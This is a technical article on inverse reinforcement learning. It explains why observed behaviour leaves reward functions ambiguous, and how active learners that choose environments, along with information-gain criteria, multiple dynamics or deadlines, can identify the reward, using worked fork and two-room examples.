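# Active and incremental inverse reinforcement learning

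## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why behaviour leaves it ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent values from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead takes observed behaviour and a description of the surroundings, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The observed agent, often a person, is called the expert, and the system that infers the reward function is called the learner.

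Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer people's utility functions from their choices. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and found that there are usually a great many.

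How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward function is acceptable if the goal is only to have a machine imitate the expert and the function helps it do so, but not if the goal is to learn what a person or an animal actually wants.

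### States, rewards and policies

An environment consists of states, actions and dynamics. For a person walking through a building, the states could be positions on the floor plan and the actions steps in each direction. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s. In some papers, the reward also depends on the action, or on both the action and the next state. An environment with a reward function is a Markov decision process.

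A policy π is a rule that gives the action in every state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that lies four steps ahead is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, now. The value of a state under a policy, V_π(s), is the discounted total that the policy collects on average from that state onwards. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

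V_π(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V_π over the next state, when the agent follows π)

The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a, even if π would choose another, and then follows π. A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q-value. At least one such policy always exists, and often there are several. Q(s, a) without a subscript stands for the Q-value when all later actions are optimal.

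### The condition for a reward to fit

Suppose the learner knows the environment and has seen the expert's entire policy, and suppose for now that the expert makes no mistakes. Which reward functions are consistent with that policy?

With d states, R and V_π become columns of d numbers, and the dynamics become tables. Let P_a be the d-by-d matrix whose rows hold the next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a, and P_π the matrix for an agent who follows π. The Bellman equation is then V_π = R + γP_πV_π, which solves to V_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward in the present state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so one action beats another only through the states it leads to. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when P_πV_π is at least as large as P_aV_π in every state and for every action a. Putting in the solution for V_π gives Ng and Russell's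 condition, in the form in which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The learner knows the dynamics, the discount and the observed policy, which together determine everything to the left of R. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. With k actions there are d(k − 1) of them, excluding comparisons of an action with itself. Each inequality restricts the reward function to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and the consistent set contains the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

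The all-zero reward is always consistent with the observed behaviour, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is optimal under it, including the observed one. Doubling every number in a consistent reward function also gives another consistent one. Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from the kind that further observation can reduce.

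Ng and Russell chose one reward function from the set, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it adds no evidence about which reward function is correct. More recent work often keeps the whole set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a set of constraints for each of several imperfect demonstrators, based on a declared level of imperfection for each, and intersect these sets. The joint set never grows as data come in, though a new demonstrator may leave it unchanged.

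### A fork with two objects

A small example shows how an observation can leave the set of candidate rewards unchanged. An expert stands at a fork where one path leads to object x in m steps and the other leads to object y in n steps. The episode ends when the expert reaches either object. Nothing else gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner knows that x is worth 10 to the expert, but knows only that y is worth 1, 3, 5 or 7, and initially treats these four values as equally likely.

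From the fork, x is worth 0.9ᵐ × 10 and y is worth 0.9ⁿ × R(y). If the expert walks to x, Ng and Russell's condition comes down to a single inequality at the fork:

0.9ᵐ × 10 ≥ 0.9ⁿ × R(y)

With equal distances, the powers of 0.9 cancel, leaving 10 ≥ R(y). All four candidates satisfy this, so a perfect expert takes x under each of them. The expert may have a definite value for y, but watching it choose at this fork, even a hundred times, doesn't let the learner rule out any candidate.

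### Experts who make mistakes

Real people do not always choose the best action, and a learner that assumes they do will rule out the true reward function at the first slip. Most methods therefore assume a noisy expert. In the Boltzmann-rational model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value:

Pr(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the expert in state s. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows without limit the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

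A closely related model is the entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their action choices, a measure of how spread out those choices are. The formula has the same form, with 1/λ in place of β, but its Q-values account for the randomness in the expert's own later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because any mistake on the faster route would set them back. The two models coincide when only one decision remains, as at the fork.

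A noisy expert can do anything with some probability, so behaviour no longer excludes reward functions outright. It makes some more plausible than others. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability that an expert with that reward would have acted as observed. For observed states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … Bayes' theorem gives

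Pr(R | behaviour) ∝ Pr(R) × Pr(a₁ | s₁, R) × Pr(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

and each factor comes from the formula for the noisy expert, with Q-values computed under R. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominators of the factors into that rescaling, which is a shortcut, because the denominators differ between reward functions. Without them, adding the same amount to every state's reward would raise a candidate's score while its predictions stayed the same. Later work such as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the denominator out.

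If both objects in the earlier fork example are four steps away, β = 1, and only the choice of path is noisy, then object x is worth 6.56 from the fork, and the formula gives the following.

| Worth of y | Discounted worth at the fork | Chance that the expert takes y | Belief after the expert takes x | Belief after the expert takes y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.3% | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.0% | 26% | 6% |
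| 5 | 3.28 | 3.6% | 25% | 21% |
| 7 | 4.59 | 12.3% | 23% | 71% |

We therefore learn something from the noisy expert even at a fork where the perfect expert's choice is uninformative. A walk to y would be strong evidence that y is worth 7. But averaged over the four candidates, the noisy expert walks to y only about once in 23 visits, and the usual walk to x hardly changes the candidates' probabilities, which started at 25% each.

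Nor does noise cure the ambiguity in general, even for a learner with unlimited data. Cao and colleagues proved this for the entropy-regularised expert, with rewards attached to states and actions. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state after a)

produces exactly the observed policy π, and v turns out to be its value function. A count shows why there must be such freedom. With d states and k actions there are dk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a complete policy supplies only d(k − 1) independent numbers, and d remain open. Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, but that total mixes the immediate reward with the prospects of the state it leads to, and the learner cannot pull the two apart. The terms in v are an instance of what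 the field calls potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

### Acting on the reward somewhere else

This ambiguity is mostly harmless in the environment where the learner made its observations. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of the expert, any reward function that fits the behaviour has the same optimal policies in that environment as the true one. For a perfect expert, this holds only if the expert is seen to use all the best actions wherever several are equally good. Otherwise the all-zero reward also fits the behaviour, and a machine that adopts it may do anything, because every policy is optimal under it.

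But the main reason to infer a reward, and not just copy the policy, is to use it elsewhere. A copied policy is tied to the dynamics in which the expert acted, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, while a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the dynamics change. In Cao and colleagues' formula, v is averaged over next states under the old dynamics, so under new dynamics the terms in v no longer cancel. They leave a spurious reward equal to γ times the difference between the new and the old average of v, which varies from action to action and can change which action is best.

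Skalse and Abate give a worst-case version in which the reward can also depend on the next state. They define the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the two rank policies. If the dynamics change in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour will be at distance 1 from each other. A change in the discount factor generally has the same effect. The theorem about dynamics does not apply if rewards depend only on the state and the action. Neither theorem describes a typical case, but they rule out a general guarantee that a small change in the environment causes only a small error.

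The loss this ambiguity can cause is easy to calculate in the fork example. Suppose a machine has watched a perfect expert choose between x and y at equal distances, and must now act for that expert at a new fork where x is eight steps away and y is two. Going to x yields a discounted reward of 4.30. Going to y yields 5.67 if y is worth 7, and 4.05 or less otherwise. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by the learner's beliefs. The average worth of y is 4, which is discounted to 3.24 at two steps, so the machine goes to x. That choice is right for three of the four candidate reward functions and loses 1.37 on the fourth. More demonstrations at the old fork would not improve the machine's chance of choosing correctly.

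People who write reward functions by hand face a similar problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who check a reward against the training scenarios they have in mind. The machine then encounters a new type of terrain, where the same reward leads to unintended behaviour.

### Learners that do more than watch

The usual IRL learner is passive. It receives finished demonstrations from an environment that somebody else chose, and it controls only how it interprets them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this observation about Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods, the two most popular families.

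An active learner chooses the conditions under which the expert acts. Bajgar and colleagues let it choose the state where a demonstration begins, Amin and Singh let it choose whole environments, and Villin and colleagues let it choose the dynamics. This makes sense when changing the setting is easier than getting more of the expert's time. Villin and colleagues mention a robotics laboratory, which can easily vary an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In the fork example, an active learner would set m and n.

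An incremental learner revises its estimate before the demonstration is over. The Bayesian formula allows this because it has one factor per action, which the learner can multiply in as each action arrives. An expert who turns towards y has given the evidence at the first step, so a learner that waits for the expert to arrive reaches the same beliefs n − 1 steps later. The earlier estimate matters if the learner has to help or step in while the expert is still walking. The incremental learner gets no extra evidence, so at an equal-distance fork with a perfect expert it learns as little about y as the passive learner does. One system can be both active and incremental, but only the choice of m and n can make a perfect expert's decision depend on what y is worth.

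## Why a well-chosen environment reveals more about the reward

An active learner has to judge an environment before the expert has acted in it. The usual yardstick is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the learner gives the candidate reward functions the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. At the fork from the previous section, object x is worth 10 and object y is worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, so the learner starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the reward.

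When the expert acts, the learner updates its probabilities, and the drop in entropy is the information gain. The learner cannot know this drop in advance, so it averages over everything the expert might do, weighting each possibility by how likely it currently seems. The result is the expected information gain (EIG), an idea that *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) credits to a 1956 paper by Lindley. With R for the reward function and Y for the behaviour, the EIG of an environment is

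EIG = H(R) − H(R | Y)

where H(R | Y) is the average entropy that remains once the learner has seen Y. As Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain, this is the same quantity as the mutual information between R and Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so the learner can also calculate it the other way round:

EIG = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will do, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward. A good environment is therefore one where the learner cannot predict the expert's behaviour but could if it knew the reward. Choosing environments by H(Y) alone is a poor strategy. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show a similar problem with placing temperature sensors in a building. A rule that looks only at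 H(Y) tends to put sensors along the border of the area, because readings from sensors far apart are hard to predict from one another, but a sensor there wastes the part of its range that falls outside the area.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to whole demonstrations and lets the learner choose the starting state or the dynamics. Random transitions drop out of the calculation because, given the expert's actions, they are equally likely under every reward function, so only the expert's choices carry information about the reward.

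### The fork in bits

The reward determines a perfect expert's choice at the fork, so H(Y | R) is zero and the EIG equals the entropy of the predicted choice. If x is m steps away and y is n steps away, the expert walks to y when 0.9ⁿ × R(y) exceeds 0.9ᵐ × 10. This happens when R(y) exceeds 10 × 0.9^(m − n), a threshold that depends only on the difference between the distances.

| Extra steps to x (m − n) | Expert takes y if y is worth | Chance of y | EIG |
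|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | none of the four values | 0 | 0 bits |
| 4 to 6 | 7 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 to 11 | 5 or 7 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 12 to 21 | 3, 5 or 7 | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 22 or more | any of the four values | 1 | 0 bits |

If x is five steps farther away than y, for example, the dividing line is 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The expert then walks to y only if it is worth 7, which has a one-in-four chance, so the entropy of the choice is 0.81 bits. At nine extra steps the line falls to 3.87 and splits the candidates evenly. The choice then yields one bit, the most that any single choice between two paths can yield. Moving x still farther away makes the choice less informative again, and from 22 extra steps on, it is as predictable as at equal distances.

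A learner can determine the value of y with two forks if it chooses the second after seeing the result of the first. The first fork has nine extra steps. If the expert walks to y, its value is either 5 or 7, and a fork with five extra steps separates them. If the expert walks to x, the value of y is either 1 or 3, and a fork with 16 extra steps separates them, because 10 × 0.9¹⁶ = 1.85. A learner that has to fix its forks in advance needs three, because each fork splits the ordered list 1, 3, 5, 7 at one point, and two splits always leave a pair of neighbouring values together. Forks with five and nine extra steps, fixed in advance, yield 1.5 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for the adaptive pair.

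With N candidates in order of size, a fixed plan needs a fork for each of the N − 1 gaps between neighbours. An adaptive learner halves the list with each fork, so it needs only log₂ N forks, rounded up. For 16 candidates, that is 4 forks instead of 15. Neighbouring values must be far enough apart for a whole number of steps to separate them, which a ratio above 1/0.9 guarantees. No method can do better in the worst case, because singling out one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers (Nowak, 2009, *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*).

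Halving works well here because the candidates lie on a line. With several unknown rewards, there may be no environment that splits the candidates evenly. Generalised binary search instead uses the question with the most even split available at each step. Nowak gives geometric conditions under which it needs at most a constant times log N questions for N candidates. Finding the best possible sequence of questions is, in general, computationally hard (NP-complete).

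### Why later environments usually add less

Suppose the learner has seen behaviour Y₁ in one environment and is considering another, where it would see Y₂. Suppose also that the two are independent given the reward, so that a learner who knew R could not use Y₁ to improve its prediction of Y₂. Then

gain from Y₂ after Y₁ = H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | Y₁, R)

= H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | R)

≤ H(Y₂) − H(Y₂ | R) = gain from Y₂ alone

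The second line uses the independence. The inequality holds because extra information never increases uncertainty on average.

The fork with five extra steps would give the learner 0.81 bits if it came first, but it gives only 0.5 bits on average after the fork with nine. Half the time, the expert has walked to x at the nine-step fork, so y is worth 1 or 3 and the learner can already predict the answer at the five-step fork. The other half of the time, the expert has walked to y, and the five-step fork yields a full bit, more than it would have at the start. The gain from a fork therefore shrinks when averaged over the earlier answers, but it can grow after a particular answer. An adaptive learner takes advantage of this by using the five-step fork only when it yields a full bit.

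Krause and Guestrin prove the same inequality for sets of observations of any size. A greedy rule that keeps adding the observation with the largest gain therefore collects at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the information in the best set of the same size. This guarantee applies to a learner that chooses its whole set in advance. Amin and Singh prove a similar property for the volume of the consistent set. An observation never excludes more reward functions from a smaller set than from a larger set that contains the smaller one.

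The independence assumption fails when something besides the reward is unknown and affects every choice. Suppose there is an even chance that the expert mixes up the two signposts at every fork, and so walks to x when aiming for y. The fork with nine extra steps now reveals nothing about y, because both choices are equally likely whatever y is worth. A fork between x and an empty path reveals whether the expert is confused, but by itself it also reveals nothing about y. Together, the two forks provide a full bit of information about y. Krause and Guestrin give the abstract version of this example, with two coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ.

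A bit of information about the reward also doesn't always help a machine decide what to do. In the previous section, a machine had to act for the expert at a new fork, with x eight steps away and y two. Going to y is right only if y is worth 7, and without further evidence the machine goes to x. This loses 1.37 if y is worth 7, which has a probability of one quarter, so the machine's expected policy regret, the value it loses on average by not knowing the reward, is 0.34. One observation of a perfect expert would change this as follows.

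| Extra steps to x at the observed fork | Information about the worth of y | Information about the right path at the new fork | Expected policy regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| 9 | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.81 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.34 |

The most useful fork for this decision differs from the one that reveals most about the reward. Forks with 5 and 16 extra steps give equal information about y, but only the one with 5 removes any regret. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the EIG can be defined for almost any quantity, including predictions about the future. A learner that knows which decision it faces can therefore seek information about that decision directly. A learner that will face many unknown environments has more reason to seek information about the whole reward function.

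### How many environments a perfect expert requires

The same counting argument limits how much one environment can reveal in larger problems. An environment with d states and two actions in each has 2^d possible policies, so seeing a perfect expert's entire policy gives the learner at most d bits about the reward. With k actions in each state, the limit is d log₂ k bits.

Now suppose each of the d rewards lies between 0 and 1, and the learner must place each in the correct interval of width ε. There are (1/ε)^d combinations, and if all are equally likely, the learner starts with d log₂(1/ε) bits of uncertainty. At d bits per environment, it needs at least log₂(1/ε) environments. For a precision of 0.01, that means at least seven environments, regardless of the number of states.

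To reach this limit, the expert's possible choices would have to be equally likely in every state of every environment, and the choices would have to be independent of each other. Amin and Singh come close when the learner can design the dynamics freely. They use a binary search that runs in all states in parallel and needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments. If the learner sees only one trajectory per environment, the limit is much lower, at one bit per step.

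### What a noisy expert's choices give away

For a noisy expert, H(Y | R) is no longer zero, and the EIG excludes the part of the behaviour that is noise. The following figures are for a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 whose only noisy decision is the choice of path.

| Steps to x | Steps to y | EIG, perfect expert | EIG, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 13 | 4 | 1 bit | 0.27 bits |
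| 10 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.40 bits |

When the expert's choices are noisy, the learner loses most of the bit it would have gained at the well-chosen forks, but it gains a little information at the equal-distance fork. The absolute distances now matter too. When both objects are three steps closer, discounting shrinks their values less, so the gap between them is wider and the expert makes fewer mistakes.

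In return, a noisy expert reveals magnitudes. Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula gives

log(Pr(y) / Pr(x)) = β × (0.9ⁿ × R(y) − 0.9ᵐ × 10)

A perfect expert's choices show only whether the difference on the right is positive, while the noisy expert's long-run frequencies also show how large it is. If the expert takes y on 12.3% of visits to the equal-distance fork, the left side is −1.97. Adding x's discounted 6.56 gives 4.59, and dividing by 0.9⁴ gives 7. With enough visits, the learner could find the worth of y even if it could be any number, at a fork where a perfect expert would have taught it nothing. This works only if the learner knows β, because an expert with twice the β and half the rewards would produce the same frequencies.

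Repeated visits are independent given the reward, so by the argument above, none adds more on average than the first. The learner therefore needs more than 50 visits to the equal-distance fork, at 0.04 bits each, to remove 2 bits of uncertainty. At the fork with ten steps to x and one to y, it needs at least six. A carefully chosen fork therefore makes even a noisy expert worth observing.

Much of the theory of noisy search assumes a simpler kind of noise, in which each yes-or-no answer is wrong with a fixed probability p. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) gives the information in one such answer as 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%. Nowak shows that keeping a weight for every candidate and adjusting the weights after each answer, as Bayesian IRL does, is more efficient than repeating every question and taking a majority vote. A Boltzmann-rational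 expert does not fit the fixed-error model well, because its error rate approaches one half as the two options approach equal value, which is where a binary search ends up asking its questions. The expert's indecision there still helps the learner, because it is evidence that the values are close.

When the expert is noisy, an observation can provide information about the reward without reducing policy regret. After one walk to y at the fork with 13 and 4 steps, the machine's average estimate of y rises from 4 to 5.26. The machine still goes to x at the new fork, because y is the better choice there only if the estimate exceeds 5.31. Two walks to y raise the estimate to 5.89, and the machine goes to y instead. One planned visit therefore doesn't reduce the expected regret, while two reduce it from 0.34 to 0.18. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value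 of information for a decision need not diminish, and similarly explains that it can take several observations to justify a change of action. A learner that looks only one observation ahead and counts only regret might stop too early.

The calculation is easy at the fork because there are two outcomes and four candidates. For longer demonstrations, the learner has to sample reward functions, simulate the expert under each, and average the probability of each simulated demonstration over more sampled reward functions. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error of this nested scheme usually falls no faster than C^(−2/3), where C is the total number of samples, compared with C⁻¹ for ordinary averaging. They also warn that the EIG is only as good as the model used to compute it, which in IRL includes the model of the expert's mistakes.

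### The freedom that one environment leaves

If the learner knows every action probability exactly, the ceiling of d bits per environment no longer applies, because a probability is a real number and can carry unlimited information. Even so, one environment is generally not enough. The previous section quoted the formula of Cao and colleagues for all the reward functions that fit an entropy-regularised expert. It follows from three equations, in which E[·] is an average over the next state s′ after action a:

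Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The sum runs over the actions. The logarithm of the last equation is λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and inserting the first equation gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows everything on the right except V, and it cannot infer V from the behaviour because any function v could take the place of V. Suppose r is defined by the formula with an arbitrary v, and v is taken as the value function. Then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the second equation gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equations, and it is their only solution because γ is below 1. The resulting policy is the observed π.

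The part v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is the potential shaping mentioned earlier, and it works like a loan. If v is 2 in some state and 0 elsewhere, the expert receives an extra 2 there but pays 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the action that leads into it. A payment of 1.8 now and a receipt of 2 one step later cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9. Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … nearly everything cancels:

(v(s₀) − γv(s₁)) + γ(v(s₁) − γv(s₂)) + γ²(v(s₂) − γv(s₃)) + … = v(s₀)

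The expert collects an extra v(s₀) whatever it does, so it has no reason to behave differently. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of reward shaping in 1999.

### How a second environment removes it

Now let an expert with the same reward act in a second environment, which has the same states and actions but different dynamics. The formula holds in both, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

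where the subscripts mark the environment. With d states and k actions this is a system of dk linear equations in 2d unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. Using P_a and P′_a for the next-state probabilities under action a in the two environments, the equations for that action are

(I − γ₁P_a)v₁ − (I − γ₂P′_a)v₂ = λ log π₂(a | ·) − λ log π₁(a | ·)

Once the learner has v₁, the formula gives the reward. The reward can be determined only up to a constant, since adding the same amount to every reward shifts v₁ and v₂ by constants and changes no behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to such a constant if no other ambiguity remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the blocks (I −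 γ₁P_a, I − γ₂P′_a) for all k actions into one matrix with 2d columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2d − 1. The test does not involve the reward, so a learner can run it before asking for a demonstration.

According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the second environment does not help if some non-trivial shaping in one environment gives the same reward function as a shaping in the other.

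This can happen even when the dynamics clearly differ, as in an example with two rooms, A and B. At every step the expert aims for one room but may end up in the other. On a level floor, it ends up in B with probability 80% when aiming for B and 20% when aiming for A, whichever room it starts from. A sloping floor raises both probabilities by ten percentage points, to 90% and 30%. On a slippery floor, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The table gives the shaping reward v(s) − 0.9E[v(s′)] for v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 1.

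| Room and action | Level floor | Sloping floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, aim for A | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| In A, aim for B | −0.72 | −0.81 | −0.54 |
| In B, aim for A | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| In B, aim for B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Every number for the sloping floor is 0.09 lower than the corresponding number for the level floor. The slope changes where the expert ends up, but not how much difference the expert's choice makes. Adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour, so a false reward made by adding the level-floor column to the true reward fits the expert perfectly on both floors. Rolland and colleagues' matrix has rank 2 here, and identification requires rank 3.

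The slippery floor changes that. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 per step in room B and nothing in room A, with λ = 1. On the level and sloping floors, the true and the false reward both predict that the expert aims for B 57% of the time. On the slippery floor, the true reward predicts 52% and the false one 43%. The two reward functions now give different rooms as the better target. A machine with the false reward would therefore go wrong on the slippery floor, and the learner can discover the error there.

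Two environments can differ enough to make the reward identifiable in theory, but so little that learning it takes far more data. If the slippery floor is replaced with one where the figures are 79.5% and 20.5%, almost the same as on the level floor, the rank is still 3 and the reward is still identifiable in theory. But the predictions of the true and the false reward now differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. The learner would need about 50,000 observed choices before that gap was as large as one standard error of the observed frequency, compared with about 30 on the slippery floor. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies do not turn into large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that when the dynamics are known only to within an error ε, the rank condition holds for the true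 dynamics if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, a measure of how close it is to losing a further rank, exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. Villin and colleagues quantify how much each environment reveals with a curvature, which measures how strongly the behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward.

Rolland and colleagues often found the rank condition easy to meet in their experiments. It held for all 100 random problems they generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for a 100-square grid where the expert's moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. On this grid, they recovered the reward up to a constant.

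Changing only the discount factor can also work, because the loan described above balances at only one interest rate. The condition is that the matrix of differences between the actions' next-state probabilities has rank d − 1, which the two rooms satisfy on any of the three floors. Changing the dynamics cannot help if the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. The shaping reward v(s) − γv(s′) then cancels along every trajectory under any dynamics with the same discount factor, so leaving it undetermined does no harm under those dynamics.

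Some problems fail the rank test however many environments the learner uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with a variable, such as the weather, that develops on its own and that the expert cannot influence, directly or indirectly. If the expert enjoys sunshine, this never shows in its choices. The researchers confirmed the result on a windy grid with 400 states, but after observing experts under four different wind distributions, they could still compute the best policy for any other wind distribution. In a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity, the rank was 552 and identification required 799, but two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third with much larger shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could identify it exactly.

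### When one environment is enough

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Suppose the expert has a fixed number of steps, the reward does not change over time, and the learner sees how the expert acts at every stage. With many steps left, the expert's choice reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards of many future steps, but on the last step it reflects only the immediate reward. The learner therefore observes choices based on several different mixtures of immediate and future reward, all under the same dynamics.

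In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when this suffices for deterministic dynamics, a known starting state and an entropy-regularised expert. With λ = 1, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one trajectory is e times as common as another, its total reward is higher by 1, so the frequencies determine every trajectory's total reward up to a shared constant. The remaining task is to split these totals into rewards for individual state-action pairs. Without discounting, each trajectory gives one linear equation in those rewards, whose coefficients are the number of times the trajectory passes through each pair.

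These equations can still leave an ambiguity. An expert who has to move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step alternates between black and white. If the learner adds 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracts 1 from every white one, the totals of all trajectories with the same start and length change by the same amount, so the expert's behaviour cannot reveal the error. Kim and colleagues prove that such regular cycles are the only obstacle when the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other. In that case, a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of all possible loops have no common divisor above 1.

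The method can fail when the dynamics are random. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the expert acts the same way whether or not one of the states is worth 10 more than the rest. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics where the expert has enough control, with at least as many independent actions in each state as there are possible next states.

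With deterministic dynamics, the problem is easy to fix. A single place where the expert can stand still creates a loop of length one, so the loop lengths cannot share a divisor greater than one. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should build the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

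## An experimenter who can rebuild the environment: Amin and Singh, 2016

Amin and Singh introduced a new model of IRL in which the learner picks one environment after another and watches the same expert act in each. They based it on the idea that a researcher who can build one maze for a mouse can usually build several. Earlier active learners stayed in a single environment and queried the expert's action in a particular state, or queried the expert's reward directly.

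### Differences that no experiment can detect

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, the dynamics and the discount factor. Only the two changes familiar from the earlier sections always give an equivalent reward function: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which changes the units, and adding the same amount to every state. To compare reward functions, Amin and Singh therefore put each one on a common scale:

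R_c(s) = (R(s) − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

On this canonical scale, the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. The reward functions (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) both become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so they represent the same preferences.

If two reward functions differ on the canonical scale, there is some environment where an expert would act differently under each. Suppose they agree on the best and the worst state, but another state is worth 0.3 under one and 0.5 under the other. The experimenter can offer the expert a choice between staying in that state forever and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of ending up in the best state forever and a 60% chance of ending up in the worst. An expert who values the state at 0.3 takes the gamble, and one who values it at 0.5 stays.

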